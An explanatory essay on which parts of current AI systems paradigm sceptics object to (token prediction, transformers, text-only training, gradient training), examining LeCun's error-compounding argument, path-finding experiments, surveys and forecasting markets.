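# What AI paradigm sceptics are sceptical of: next-token prediction, transformers, text-only training or gradient-trained networks

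## What are critics of the current AI paradigm criticising?

Developers train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on very large collections of text. Many people in the field expect successors of these models to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Several well-known researchers disagree and say the "current paradigm" is a dead end or lacks something essential.

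A critic can object to one part of the current AI paradigm and accept the rest. A typical language model is a neural network with a transformer architecture. It is trained by gradient descent, mostly on text, and it writes one small piece of text at a time.

### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its inputs are numbers that represent text or the pixels of an image. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to them, and passes the results to the next layer. The output is noise when the weights are random, so training searches for weights that make it useful.

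Gradient descent is the usual way to search for a network's weights. For example, a network with a single weight w might multiply its input by w. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and w starts at 1, then the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 1 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2 and the error drops to 0.64. Training a large model repeats this process many thousands of times, adjusting billions of weights at once. A gradient-trained network is any network that gets its weights this way, and "deep learning" is the common name for training networks of many layers like this.

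The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is one design for such a network. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. In a step called attention, the network computes how relevant every other position is to each position and mixes in their contents accordingly. A model that writes from left to right also has a causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later ones. A state-space model such as Mamba uses a different design. It keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at each token, whereas a transformer draws directly on all the preceding text.

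Next-token prediction is a training objective. The network reads some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. With a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. Gradient descent lowers the sum of these penalties over the training text.

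Autoregressive generation is a way of producing text once training is over. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole sequence is then the product of the individual steps. For a text of three tokens a, b and c, with the bar read as "given", that comes to:

$$P(a, b, c) = P(a) \times P(b \mid a) \times P(c \mid a, b)$$

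Text-only training means that written text is all the network ever learns from: no images, no sound, no actions with consequences.

Developers then usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, and a human rater, a second model or an automatic checker scores them. The update raises the probability of the token sequences that scored well. Gradient descent still updates the weights, and the model still writes one token at a time, but training now rewards answers that score well instead of resemblance to text that somebody had written.

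### Training objective and run time

Critics often treat next-token prediction, which is how a model learns, and autoregressive generation, which is how it writes, as the same thing. In Columbia Engineering's account of a talk by Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, he called current systems "autoregressive LLMs" and then faulted them for being trained to predict the next word, which he described as "kind of a hack".

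In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) object to conflating next-token prediction during training with next-token prediction at run time. During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, a practice known as teacher forcing, whereas at run time it predicts from its own output. For example, a model training on a ten-step proof predicts the tenth step from nine correct ones, but when it writes a proof itself, it predicts the tenth step from the nine it has produced, including any mistakes.

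A model can fail in two ways. It may have learned to predict very well but still make an early error at run time that leads to further errors. LeCun's best-known argument is about this kind of failure, which software that checks the work and backtracks might repair. Alternatively, training may never have produced an accurate predictor, in which case checking can't recover a plan that the model did not learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple path-finding task on which teacher forcing failed in this second way. It failed with both a transformer and Mamba, which suggests that the problem is the training objective rather than the architecture.

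Engineers can change the training objective without changing how the model generates output at run time, and vice versa. Multi-token prediction changes the objective. In the typical design, described in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), several prediction heads share one network and each predicts a different future token. At run time, some programs generate a block of tokens at once to save time. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the same trained model can produce different output distributions under different generation procedures. There are now enough intermediate methods that *A Generalized Formalism of Auto-Regressive Decoding for Speech Processing* (2026) seeks explicit criteria for calling a method autoregressive.

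### Four levels of criticism

Below, "level" means the class of systems that a critique targets. Four levels come up often: left-to-right token prediction, transformers, text-only training and gradient-trained networks. The best-known critics' targets are roughly as follows.

- Yann LeCun aims mostly at autoregressive language models, which LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, pronounced "doomed".
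- Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, aims at learning from human text: language models, he said in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, "are about mimicking people".
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, aims at deep learning without symbols, as in his essay *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*.
- François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, aims at curve-fitting without program search; his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* calls the main weaknesses of these models "inherent to curve fitting".

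None of the four has focused his criticism on the transformer itself. Criticism of the transformer comes largely from theorists, who prove limits on what it can compute.

These placements are approximate, and LeCun's is the loosest. In the slides where he condemns autoregression, he also recommends giving up generative models and calls for systems that learn how the world works from video. By April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), his main complaint was that language models learn from huge amounts of text and cannot predict the consequences of actions. An autoregressive model with better data could in principle overcome this, so the complaint is different from his objection to generating text token by token. His preferred replacement, JEPA, is a neural network trained by gradients.

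Marcus and Chollet criticise the widest class, gradient-trained networks, but neither wants to abandon them. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and logic like those in ordinary computer code. Ndea, the laboratory that Chollet co-founded, gives its first goal as merging deep learning with program synthesis, the search for an explicit program that fits given examples. In the design that The Decoder describes, deep learning proposes promising candidates and a symbolic search assembles them. Marcus and Chollet therefore claim that gradient-trained networks are not enough by themselves, which is much weaker than claiming that such networks have no place in a general intelligence. The weaker view is common. Scientific American reports a survey in which most respondents thought that a large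 amount of symbolic AI would have to be added.

Sutton and Chollet also object that a language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, a complaint that fits none of the four levels. Chollet's textbook likens the result to a static database, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton finds it absurd to expect expertise from something that no longer learns. The interviewers offer a partial counterexample, the coding tool Cursor, whose autocomplete model receives new weights from user data. Javed, Sutton's co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab, accepts that this is continual learning but considers it inefficient because each update pools data from thousands of users. Sutton and Javed's own remedy keeps backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, and adds a steady supply of new random units. It changes when and how a network learns but stays largely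 within the gradient-trained class.

### Overlapping choices

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* comes close to nesting the levels inside one another. Its evolutionary tree runs from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to the transformer in 2017. Chatbots and chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before its answer) appear as later developments. The tree is useful for asking how far back a new paradigm would have to branch off, but its single entry for "Transformer, LLM" combines choices that engineers can make separately.

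A transformer trained by gradients on text alone need not write from left to right. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) replaces next-token prediction in one of two models and keeps the rest of the set-up nearly the same. Both models are twelve-layer transformers, trained on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories for 20,000 steps with the same optimiser. One learned to predict the next token. The other is a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills in positions over many passes, beginning with those it is most confident about. To build it, Vicentino removed the causal mask, changed the objective to predicting masked tokens, and added a component that gives the network a measure of how much of the text is still noise. The autoregressive model began 99.8% of its stories with "Once", while 93.4% of the diffusion model's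 stories had a five-word opening that no other story shared. Some of that gap may come from the sampling settings, since only the diffusion model ran with a penalty on repetition.

The table marks seven systems on each level. GPT-2 is OpenAI's text model from 2019. Claude Opus 4.7 represents the multimodal reasoning models of 2026. Anthropic publishes little about its architecture, so the "yes" under "transformer" is based on what is generally understood. LLaDA, which has 8 billion weights, is one of the diffusion models that Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues tested in *Diffusion Language Models* (2026). V-JEPA is a video model from Meta that follows LeCun's plan. NEAT, an algorithm from 2002, mutates and recombines small networks and keeps the ones that perform best. AlexNot is a program synthesiser with no neural network. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving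 is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) that it solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

| System | Left-to-right token prediction | Transformer | Text-only training | Gradient-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (text-only GPT-style model) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (multimodal reasoning model) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| LLaDA (diffusion language model) | no | yes | yes | yes |
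| Mamba language model (state-space model) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| V-JEPA (JEPA video model) | no | yes | no | yes |
| NEAT network (evolved network) | no | no | no | no |
| AlexNot (program synthesiser) | no | no | no | no |

Left-to-right prediction, the transformer and text-only training overlap, but none contains another. Mamba, for example, predicts from left to right without being a transformer, and LLaDA is a transformer that doesn't generate text from left to right. A claim about transformers is therefore neither narrower nor wider than a claim about autoregressive models. Both are narrower than a claim about gradient-trained networks, because every system in the table with a "yes" in any column also has one in the last column. These relations determine whether evidence for a narrow claim can support a wider one, or the other way round.

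That last column includes the others only because of current practice. Claude Shannon was studying next-symbol prediction around 1950, and a program that counts which word tends to follow which can write text from left to right without a neural network. One could also evolve the weights of a transformer, with a great deal of computation. The column also combines two properties, being a neural network and being trained by gradient descent, so NEAT and AlexNot have identical rows even though NEAT produces neural networks without gradients and AlexNot uses no networks. A critic who blames gradient descent could accept NEAT as a step forward, but a critic who blames neural networks could not.

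The "yes" and "no" in the first column simplify how these models are built. Bertolani and colleagues describe block diffusion models, which produce blocks of text from left to right and fill in the tokens within each block in parallel. Several of the diffusion models they tested, including the 7-billion-weight Dream, began as autoregressive models that their developers retrained.

### What "LLM" has come to mean

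In 2022, "large language model" was a fairly exact term for a transformer that had learned next-token prediction from text, perhaps with some light reinforcement learning from human ratings to make it a polite chatbot. In slides from March 2024, LeCun still defined the autoregressive LLM this way, as a transformer that outputs one text token after another and is trained on one to two trillion tokens. He listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among the things it is not good for.

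The leading models of 2026 go by the same name but differ on several of these points. They are no longer text-only, because they also take in images. They have been trained extensively with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, write long chains of thought before replying, and routinely use search engines and run code. Mathematics has become one of their strongest subjects. As Patel reminded Sutton in 2025, such models had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

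Critics differ over whether to treat newer systems as plain LLMs. In a text that Willison reproduced on his weblog, Chollet distinguishes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from "single-generation LLMs" and describes it as program search guided by deep learning, with the chain of thought as the program. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that the coding agent Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM" because a 3,167-line file of conventional if-then code sits at its centre. LeCun makes no such exception, and in Gamble's *AI for the Real World* he calls chain of thought a "very, very inefficient" way of pushing autoregressive systems towards reasoning. "LLM" can thus mean a bare text predictor, a network after reinforcement learning, or a whole product with ordinary code wrapped around the network, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

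Sutton's criticism that language models only imitate people describes the model of 2022 well. It describes its successors less well, because they are trained with rewards for correct proofs, regardless of how a person would have written them. When Patel raised this point, Sutton agreed that a model can have a goal in mathematics, where the rules are known and finding a proof resembles ordinary planning. He denied that the same method would work in the physical world, where a system has to learn how things work from the consequences of its actions.

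## When does evidence against one claim count against another?

Most critiques of an AI paradigm fit the form "no system of class K can do X". K might be transformers, or models that learn only from text. X might be general intelligence or something more modest, such as writing a correct proof. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) recalls that around 2021 it seemed obvious to him that training on next-token prediction would never yield coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. Models trained that way later wrote coherent essays, which refuted his claim. Whether such a success also refutes another claim of this form depends on how the classes in the two claims are related.

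### Wide and narrow claims

If no system in a class can do a task, then no system in a narrower class within it can either. The reverse does not follow, because the larger class may have other members that can. For example, if no gradient-trained network can write a correct proof, then no transformer trained by gradients can. But even if no transformer can write one, some other gradient-trained network might.

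A success by a system in a narrow class also counts as a success for any wider class that contains it. If a gradient-trained transformer writes a correct proof, that refutes both the claim that transformers can't write one and the claim that gradient-trained networks can't.

The grid applies these rules to the four levels. "Supported" means systems from across the class have failed at X. "Untouched" means the outcome leaves all or a large part of the class untested. All the systems in the column headings are gradient-trained networks.

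| Claim | A text-only transformer that writes left to right does X | A text-only diffusion transformer does X | A video model that is neither a transformer nor a left-to-right predictor does X | Left-to-right models fail at X, whatever their architecture and training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No left-to-right token predictor can do X | refuted | untouched | untouched | supported |
| No transformer can do X | refuted | refuted | untouched | untouched |
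| No text-only model can do X | refuted | refuted | untouched | untouched |
| No gradient-trained network can do X | refuted | refuted | refuted | untouched |

A success by a system with no neural network in it, such as the program synthesiser AlexNot, would leave all four claims untouched.

A single success refutes the claim that a kind of system can't do a task, but no number of failures proves it, because the systems that failed may have been too small or badly trained. GPT-2 is a left-to-right predictor, a transformer and a text-only model, so when it fails at a task, we can't tell which of these traits caused the failure. To find out, researchers have to vary one trait and hold the others fixed, as Bachmann and Nagarajan did when they tested both a transformer and Mamba on their path-finding task.

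An explanation of a failure can support a wider claim than the failure itself does. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that current approaches all train "large feedforward circuits", in which signals pass from input to output without looping back. He says such circuits must be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately. If he is right, the problem affects many networks that have nothing to do with language. His example is that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs, which are not language models. His argument is the right kind of evidence for a wide claim, though its strength depends on whether he is right about circuits.

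### What this means for probabilities

Since the wide claim entails the narrow one, nobody can consistently think the wide claim more probable. Let N be the claim that language models will fall short of AGI, and W the claim that all gradient-trained networks will. Language models are gradient-trained networks, so N is true whenever W is, and

$$P(N) = P(W) + P(N \text{ and not } W) \geq P(W)$$

For example, someone might think there is a 40% chance that language models reach AGI, a 50% chance that they fall short but some other gradient-trained network reaches it, and a 10% chance that no gradient-trained network does. The probability of N is then 60% and that of W is 10%.

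People can easily break this rule by switching between narrower and broader claims. Suppose a columnist starts with these probabilities, reads about some embarrassing chatbot errors and writes that he is 80% sure "neural networks" are a dead end. A month later, a language model proves a famous theorem, and he lowers his probability that language models will fall short to 50% but leaves the 80% unchanged. His estimates now imply a probability of minus 30% that language models fall short and another kind of neural network succeeds.

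The chatbot errors did justify some change. If the columnist had learned for certain that language models will fall short, he would have had to drop the 40% scenario and scale up the other two in proportion, to about 83% and 17%. The wide claim would have risen from 10% to 17%, but only because the 40% scenario had been ruled out. The odds that some other network succeeds where language models fail would still have been five to one. He would need evidence about the other networks to change those odds, which is why three cells in the last column of the grid are marked "untouched".

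Forecasters give very different answers about deep learning and about transformers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 267 people had answered Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* by about October 2024, with a median probability of 95%. The price in Manifold's prediction market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* implies 44%. Together, these figures leave 5% for an AGI without deep learning and 51% for a deep network that is not a transformer. The comparison is rough, because the two groups answered at different times and may have used different definitions of AGI. Both questions also concern only the first AGI, and transformers could be capable of AGI even if a cheaper design gets there first.

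### Impossible, insufficient alone or inefficient

Critics also differ in how much they claim about a class of systems. The strongest claim is that the systems cannot do X at any scale, whatever is added to them. A weaker claim is that they could be part of the answer but need something more, such as a better memory or a symbolic solver. The weakest is that they can do X but need far more data, computation or money than another method would.

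A success may refute the strongest claim without refuting the weaker ones. If a language model does X with the help of a symbolic solver, it was not a dead end, but it may still be insufficient alone. If it does X unaided but needs enormous resources, the only claim left is that it is inefficient.

Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, describes a clear case of pure neural networks being inefficient. The task is to look at a scene and answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. By her account, a pure network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her hybrid, which uses a network to recognise the objects and a symbolic algorithm to reason about them, needs a tenth as many for the same accuracy and still reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. This is a good argument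 for hybrids, but it also implies that the pure network can do the task.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) makes the strongest claim, and makes it about a very wide class of systems, arguing that AGI cannot emerge from current neural network paradigms "regardless of scale". LeCun's claims about language models have grown stronger. In early 2025, he said that scaling up LLMs would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). A year later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that LLMs would never get there (Fortune, 2026). If a language model reached human level after engineers gave it a new kind of memory, the Davos claim would be false, but the earlier one could still be true.

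Fortune presented LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as agreeing that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. But in the remark it quoted, Hassabis said that today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI, which is a claim about how far they are from it. Elsewhere he has rejected the idea that large foundation models, which include LLMs, are a dead end. He expects them to be a key component of AGI, after perhaps one or two more breakthroughs in areas such as continual learning and memory.

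Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?*, a market with very little trading, gives 7% to transformers as they are and 50% to breakthroughs that build on them. Another 5% goes to other large foundation models, such as Mamba or diffusion models, and 38% to a paradigm shift such as JEPA. Most of the 93% against transformers as they are therefore reflects the view that transformers are insufficient alone, so it would be misleading to report that forecasters reject transformers by 93 to 7.

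### The AAAI survey

The survey that sceptics cite most often comes from a scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI (2025) collected answers from 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) quote its finding that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

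The 76% may not refer to all 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. The survey is also old for this field, since the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new.

More importantly, the question did not specify a level. A respondent could answer "unlikely" because they thought transformers needed a better memory or because they thought neural networks were hopeless. Respondents may also have doubted that scaling would continue at all. The words "scaling up" cover both whether scaling will keep delivering gains and whether those gains will be enough for general intelligence, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats as separate questions.

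Journalists then filled in the level for themselves, each in a different way:

- Live Science reported that the 76% had doubts about scaling up large language models.
- The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* has language models in its headline and "existing AI systems" in its text.
- Barfield, writing for the news agency AFP, took the result as apparent backing for LeCun's view of LLMs.
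- Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, where the panel's chair Francesca Rossi works, wrote that most of the researchers surveyed thought deep learning alone was not enough.
- Scientific American told its readers that AAAI had asked whether neural networks alone would be enough, and that the vast majority said no.

A separate question in the survey may explain the last two versions. AAAI asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of those who answered said half or more. This is evidence of doubt about neural networks by themselves, but it concerns reasoning, not general intelligence, and only respondents who chose the reasoning questions could answer. If all of them did, 61.8% is about 160 people, or a third of the full sample.

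Current approaches rely on gradient-trained networks, so anyone who thinks that no such network can reach AGI should also think that scaling up current approaches will fail. The same goes for anyone who rules out all transformers, if "current approaches" means today's transformer-based models. If respondents were consistent, the 76% is therefore an upper limit on the share who held either view. The survey sets no lower limit, so the share who thought neural networks could never reach AGI might have been very small.

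O'Donovan and colleagues ran a larger survey than AAAI's in mid-2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 51% of its respondents agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, and 24% disagreed. This result doesn't necessarily contradict AAAI's, because the question didn't specify a paradigm or a date. A researcher who expects AGI to come from a method nobody has invented yet could give the majority answer in both surveys.

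### Moving the target

A sceptic's target can change from one sentence to the next. In 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, said that everybody pretty much agrees that "LLMs aren't going to make it" (quoted in Willison 2023). In his next sentence, he said that "the current LLMs" were not a path to superintelligence. He said they lacked planning and failed badly at fairly simple problems that require trying something and backtracking, such as colouring a graph so that no two linked points match.

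Howard made claims about LLMs as a class, about the LLMs of 2023, and about a missing part that somebody might add. If a later model learned to backtrack in its chain of thought and solved such problems, it would show that LLMs as a class can plan, but it would not contradict what he said about the models of 2023. It would also fit his diagnosis that planning was the missing part. This vagueness may explain why he could list both LeCun and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those who agreed. Altman could accept the remark about current models without accepting LeCun's view of the whole class.

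Critics often change their claim after a counterexample. Carlini describes people who admit that they put the limit in the wrong place and then announce that a new one is the real limit. One way to change a claim is to narrow the class of systems it covers. Marcus's remark that Claude Code is not a pure LLM has this effect, since it keeps the tool's successes from counting against a claim about pure LLMs. Narrowing is logically sound and may describe the system more accurately. But the narrower claim no longer applies to the products that companies sell, so the critic can't use it to predict that those products will fail.

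Evidence that one kind of system can do a task also refutes the claim that a broader class containing it can't. If a language model has done X, then a neural network has done X, so "neural networks can't really do X" is false too. A critic who responds to the success by extending the claim to neural networks in general must therefore also change X, for example from solving the problem to understanding it. The new claim may be reasonable, but it needs its own evidence.

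Defenders do something similar when they credit "LLMs" with whatever a larger system achieves. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a Go grandmaster, used neural networks to pick out promising moves and a symbolic search to explore them. Scientific American counts it as an example of combining neural and symbolic methods, but a deep learning enthusiast could claim it as a triumph for neural networks. AlphaGo's win refutes the claim that networks have no part to play in such a program, but it does not show that they would have won without the search. Because the networks were not language models, the win is not evidence about LLMs.

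Some defenders instead treat AGI as a wholly new paradigm. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) objects that this shields AGI from the known limitations of LLMs. Defenders may hold this view, but they then concede that today's LLMs fall short, and they need a further argument to count progress in LLMs as progress towards AGI.

The question is hard to answer partly because "the current paradigm" has no agreed boundary. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines its target as transformer-based LLMs trained to predict subsequent tokens. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes today's paradigm as pretraining a large model, followed by post-training, extra computation at run time, and scaffolding (ordinary software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools). A language model that calls a symbolic solver fits within the broader definition, but the solver looks like an outside addition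 under the narrower one.

Carlini advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit now to a specific line, and to admit they were wrong if a model crosses it. Prediction markets also need a specific line before they can pay out, though some draw it better than others. Manifold's *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?* stands at 41%, and a future poll will decide what counts as an LLM. In the comments on Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, a user asks how the market would resolve for a system with hand-coded memory and control that relies on an LLM for its plans.

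The market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer has rules for that kind of question. If the AGI is a system of several models, the market's creator will judge the one that does most of the reasoning and planning. A network that mixes attention with other mechanisms counts as a transformer if attention does more than half of the work of combining information across positions, measured by the number of weights in the relevant layers. If public information does not settle the question, the creator will go by how the developers describe their system.

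## Do errors pile up when a model writes one token at a time?

### LeCun's argument

LeCun's best-known argument against autoregressive models is one line of algebra, which he put on a slide for a debate at New York University in 2023. He was still calling such models doomed at a seminar there in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Picture every possible text as a path through a tree that branches at each token. Some paths are correct answers to the user's question and the others are not. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the text out of the correct part of the tree. Suppose that e is the same at every token, that errors are independent of one another, and that a text which has gone wrong never comes right again. A text of n tokens is then correct with probability

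$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

| Length of text | Correct if e is 1% | Correct if e is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 90% | 99% |
| 100 tokens | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically 0 | 0.005% |

The half-life, the length at which the probability falls to one half, is about 0.69/e tokens. An error rate of 1% gives a half-life of 69 tokens, and a rate of 0.1% gives 693, roughly a page of English.

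Training can lower e, as LeCun wrote in posts about the slide, but it cannot eliminate the problem. Halving e only doubles the half-life. In the podcast interview behind *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he explained that e might stay high because developers can train a model on the questions that people usually ask, perhaps 80% of them, but the set of remaining prompts is enormous. In his 2024 slides, he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The redesign he wants would replace autoregressive generation with energy-based models, which score whole candidate answers.

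Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the same worry to older work on imitation learning, which gives a further reason for it. A system that learns by copying correct behaviour is never shown what to do after a mistake. Its first mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which makes further mistakes likely. Writers and editors remove most mistakes before publication, so a model trained only on published text may learn little about how to recover from its own.

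Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, credits the formula to LeCun's (2022) position paper. That paper's discussion of scaling, however, relies on two other objections, neither of which depends on errors compounding. One is that predicting tokens suits text much better than video. The other is that current models lack the abstract variables needed to weigh several interpretations or search for a good course of action.

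### Constant, independent and irreparable errors

The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its three assumptions. LeCun himself, in the Fridman interview, called independence "a very strong assumption".

A constant error rate is unrealistic because most tokens are easy. A 1,000-token answer might contain ten real decisions, each with a 1% risk of error, and 990 tokens that the model almost never gets wrong. The probability that the whole answer is correct is then 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90%. If every token had a 1% risk of error, that probability would be about 0.004%.

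Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine questions out of ten, but misinterprets the tenth and gets 10% of the tokens in its answer wrong. Its average error rate is 1% per token, yet 90% of its 1,000-token answers are flawless. However, one error may make the next more likely, which doesn't lower the chance of a flawless text but makes a flawed one harder to correct.

The third assumption, that a text never recovers from an error, matters most. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) tested it with a small experiment, giving a Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model retracted the statement and named Facebook instead, though in some runs it continued with the wrong company. Even one retraction shows that a false statement need not ruin everything that follows it.

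A defender could save the formula by counting only errors the model can't recover from. The formula would then be much harder to dispute, but we could no longer estimate e from how often a chatbot makes visible mistakes, and we would have no reason to expect it to be near 1%.

### What recovery changes

A model with two states shows how much difference recovery makes. At each token, the text is either on track or off track. A text that is on track goes off with probability e, and a text that is off track returns with probability r. If p is the probability of being on track after n tokens, then one token later it is

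$$p_{n+1} = (1-e)\,p_n + r\,(1-p_n)$$

This settles when as much probability leaves the on-track state as returns to it, which happens when ep = r(1 − p). The long-run share of time on track is therefore

$$p^* = \frac{r}{e+r}$$

For a text that starts on track, the full solution is

$$p_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

When r is zero, this is LeCun's formula. With e at 1% and r at 10%, the probability that the text is on track is 94% after 10 tokens and 91% after 100, and it stays there however long the text gets. Even if r is only 1%, the text is on track half the time in the long run.

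Whether this model or LeCun's is the right one depends on the task. In a proof or a computer program, a language model can fix a mistake and still deliver a correct result. If every token has to be right the first time, as when an agent types an account number and sends the money, LeCun's formula applies. Some tasks involve both reparable and irreparable errors. If every token carries a 0.01% risk of an irreparable error, the chance of a correct result still decays exponentially, but it takes about 6,900 tokens to halve.

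To settle the matter, Miranda proposes plotting how often real systems succeed against the length of their output and seeing which of the two curves fits better. If the curve with recovery does, there is less reason to abandon autoregression, and the relevant comparison is between autoregressive models with and without something to check their work.

LeCun's own alternative is to have systems plan with a world model, which predicts how the world will change after each action. Sawtell-Rickson adds that errors can accumulate here too, because a plan of many steps uses the model repeatedly.

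### Writing in order does not limit what a model can write

Any probability distribution over texts can be broken down into next-token probabilities without losing anything, by the chain rule of probability (the product formula for autoregressive generation given earlier). This counts against a broader intuition that often lies behind the calculation, that a system which writes one word after another can't have planned anything.

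For example, a comedian tosses a coin to choose between two punchlines, "sneakers" and "pop music", then writes the question for it. One question is about the shoes that spies wear and the other is about the music that balloons enjoy. An observer who sees only the finished jokes can still predict them from left to right. The question has a 50% chance of containing "spies" and a 50% chance of containing "balloons", and either word makes the punchline certain. A program that samples from these probabilities produces the same jokes as the comedian in the same proportions, although it writes the punchline last.

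The same is true of a distribution that contains only correct proofs. A perfect next-token predictor for it would have an e of zero and could write proofs of any length. So when errors do compound, it is because the predictor is imperfect.

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out limits to this defence. The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but not that a network of a given size can compute them (expressivity) or that training will find them (learnability). They may be hard to compute if, for example, the model has to work out a joke's punchline before choosing its first word.

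### Failures that begin in training

Bachmann and Nagarajan's own criticism concerns learnability, and their evidence is the path-finding puzzle on which next-token training failed.

The puzzle is a star-shaped graph. Several arms of equal length run outwards from a central start node, and the goal is the tip of one of them. The model receives the start, the goal and a list of the connections in random order, and has to write out the path from start to goal. The easy method is to begin at the goal and trace the only route back to the centre. When the model writes the path forwards, the first step is the hard part, because it has to identify the arm that leads to the goal before it writes anything.

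In training, the model sees the correct path up to each node and predicts the next one. After the first step, it can do this by finding the previous node in the list and copying the node connected to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn more about planning only from the first step, and to get that step right it needs the whole chain of backward steps at once. A nearly correct chain gets no credit, so gradient descent has no partial progress to build on.

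They trained small transformers (from scratch), a pretrained GPT-2 and a Mamba model on 200,000 such graphs. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random, with about 50% correct for two arms and 20% for five. To test for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan then made the models start down a random arm. The models almost always followed it to its tip, whether or not the goal was there.

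Two changes to the training helped. The first was to train the models to write the path backwards from the goal, which made the puzzle easy. The second, a form of multi-token prediction, was to replace the correct path in the model's input with meaningless filler tokens, so that the model had to predict every node from the puzzle alone. Models trained this way solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases they couldn't learn even the training examples.

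This is better evidence against next-token prediction than the exponential formula, because it identifies a mechanism and the experiments confirm it. The error comes at the first step, so it isn't caused by errors piling up. A checker could reject wrong arms until the model guessed the right one, but it couldn't supply the missing plan. Guessing takes about five attempts on average with five arms, but a problem with ten such forks in a row would have nearly ten million combinations.

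It is less certain how far the result extends beyond the puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan speculate that novels pose the same problem, because an author has to plan the backstory before writing the conflict it later resolves. But they also note an obvious remedy, training the model to write its reasoning first. The model can then trace the path backwards in its chain of thought and copy it out in forward order.

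A follow-up, *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested four tasks with many acceptable answers, designed as simplified versions of creative work. In one, a hidden graph connects parents to their children, and the model has to produce new triplets of two siblings followed by their parent. The spy joke has this structure, with "sneakers" as the parent of "spies" and "shoes". The natural method is to choose the parent first, but the parent comes last in the text.

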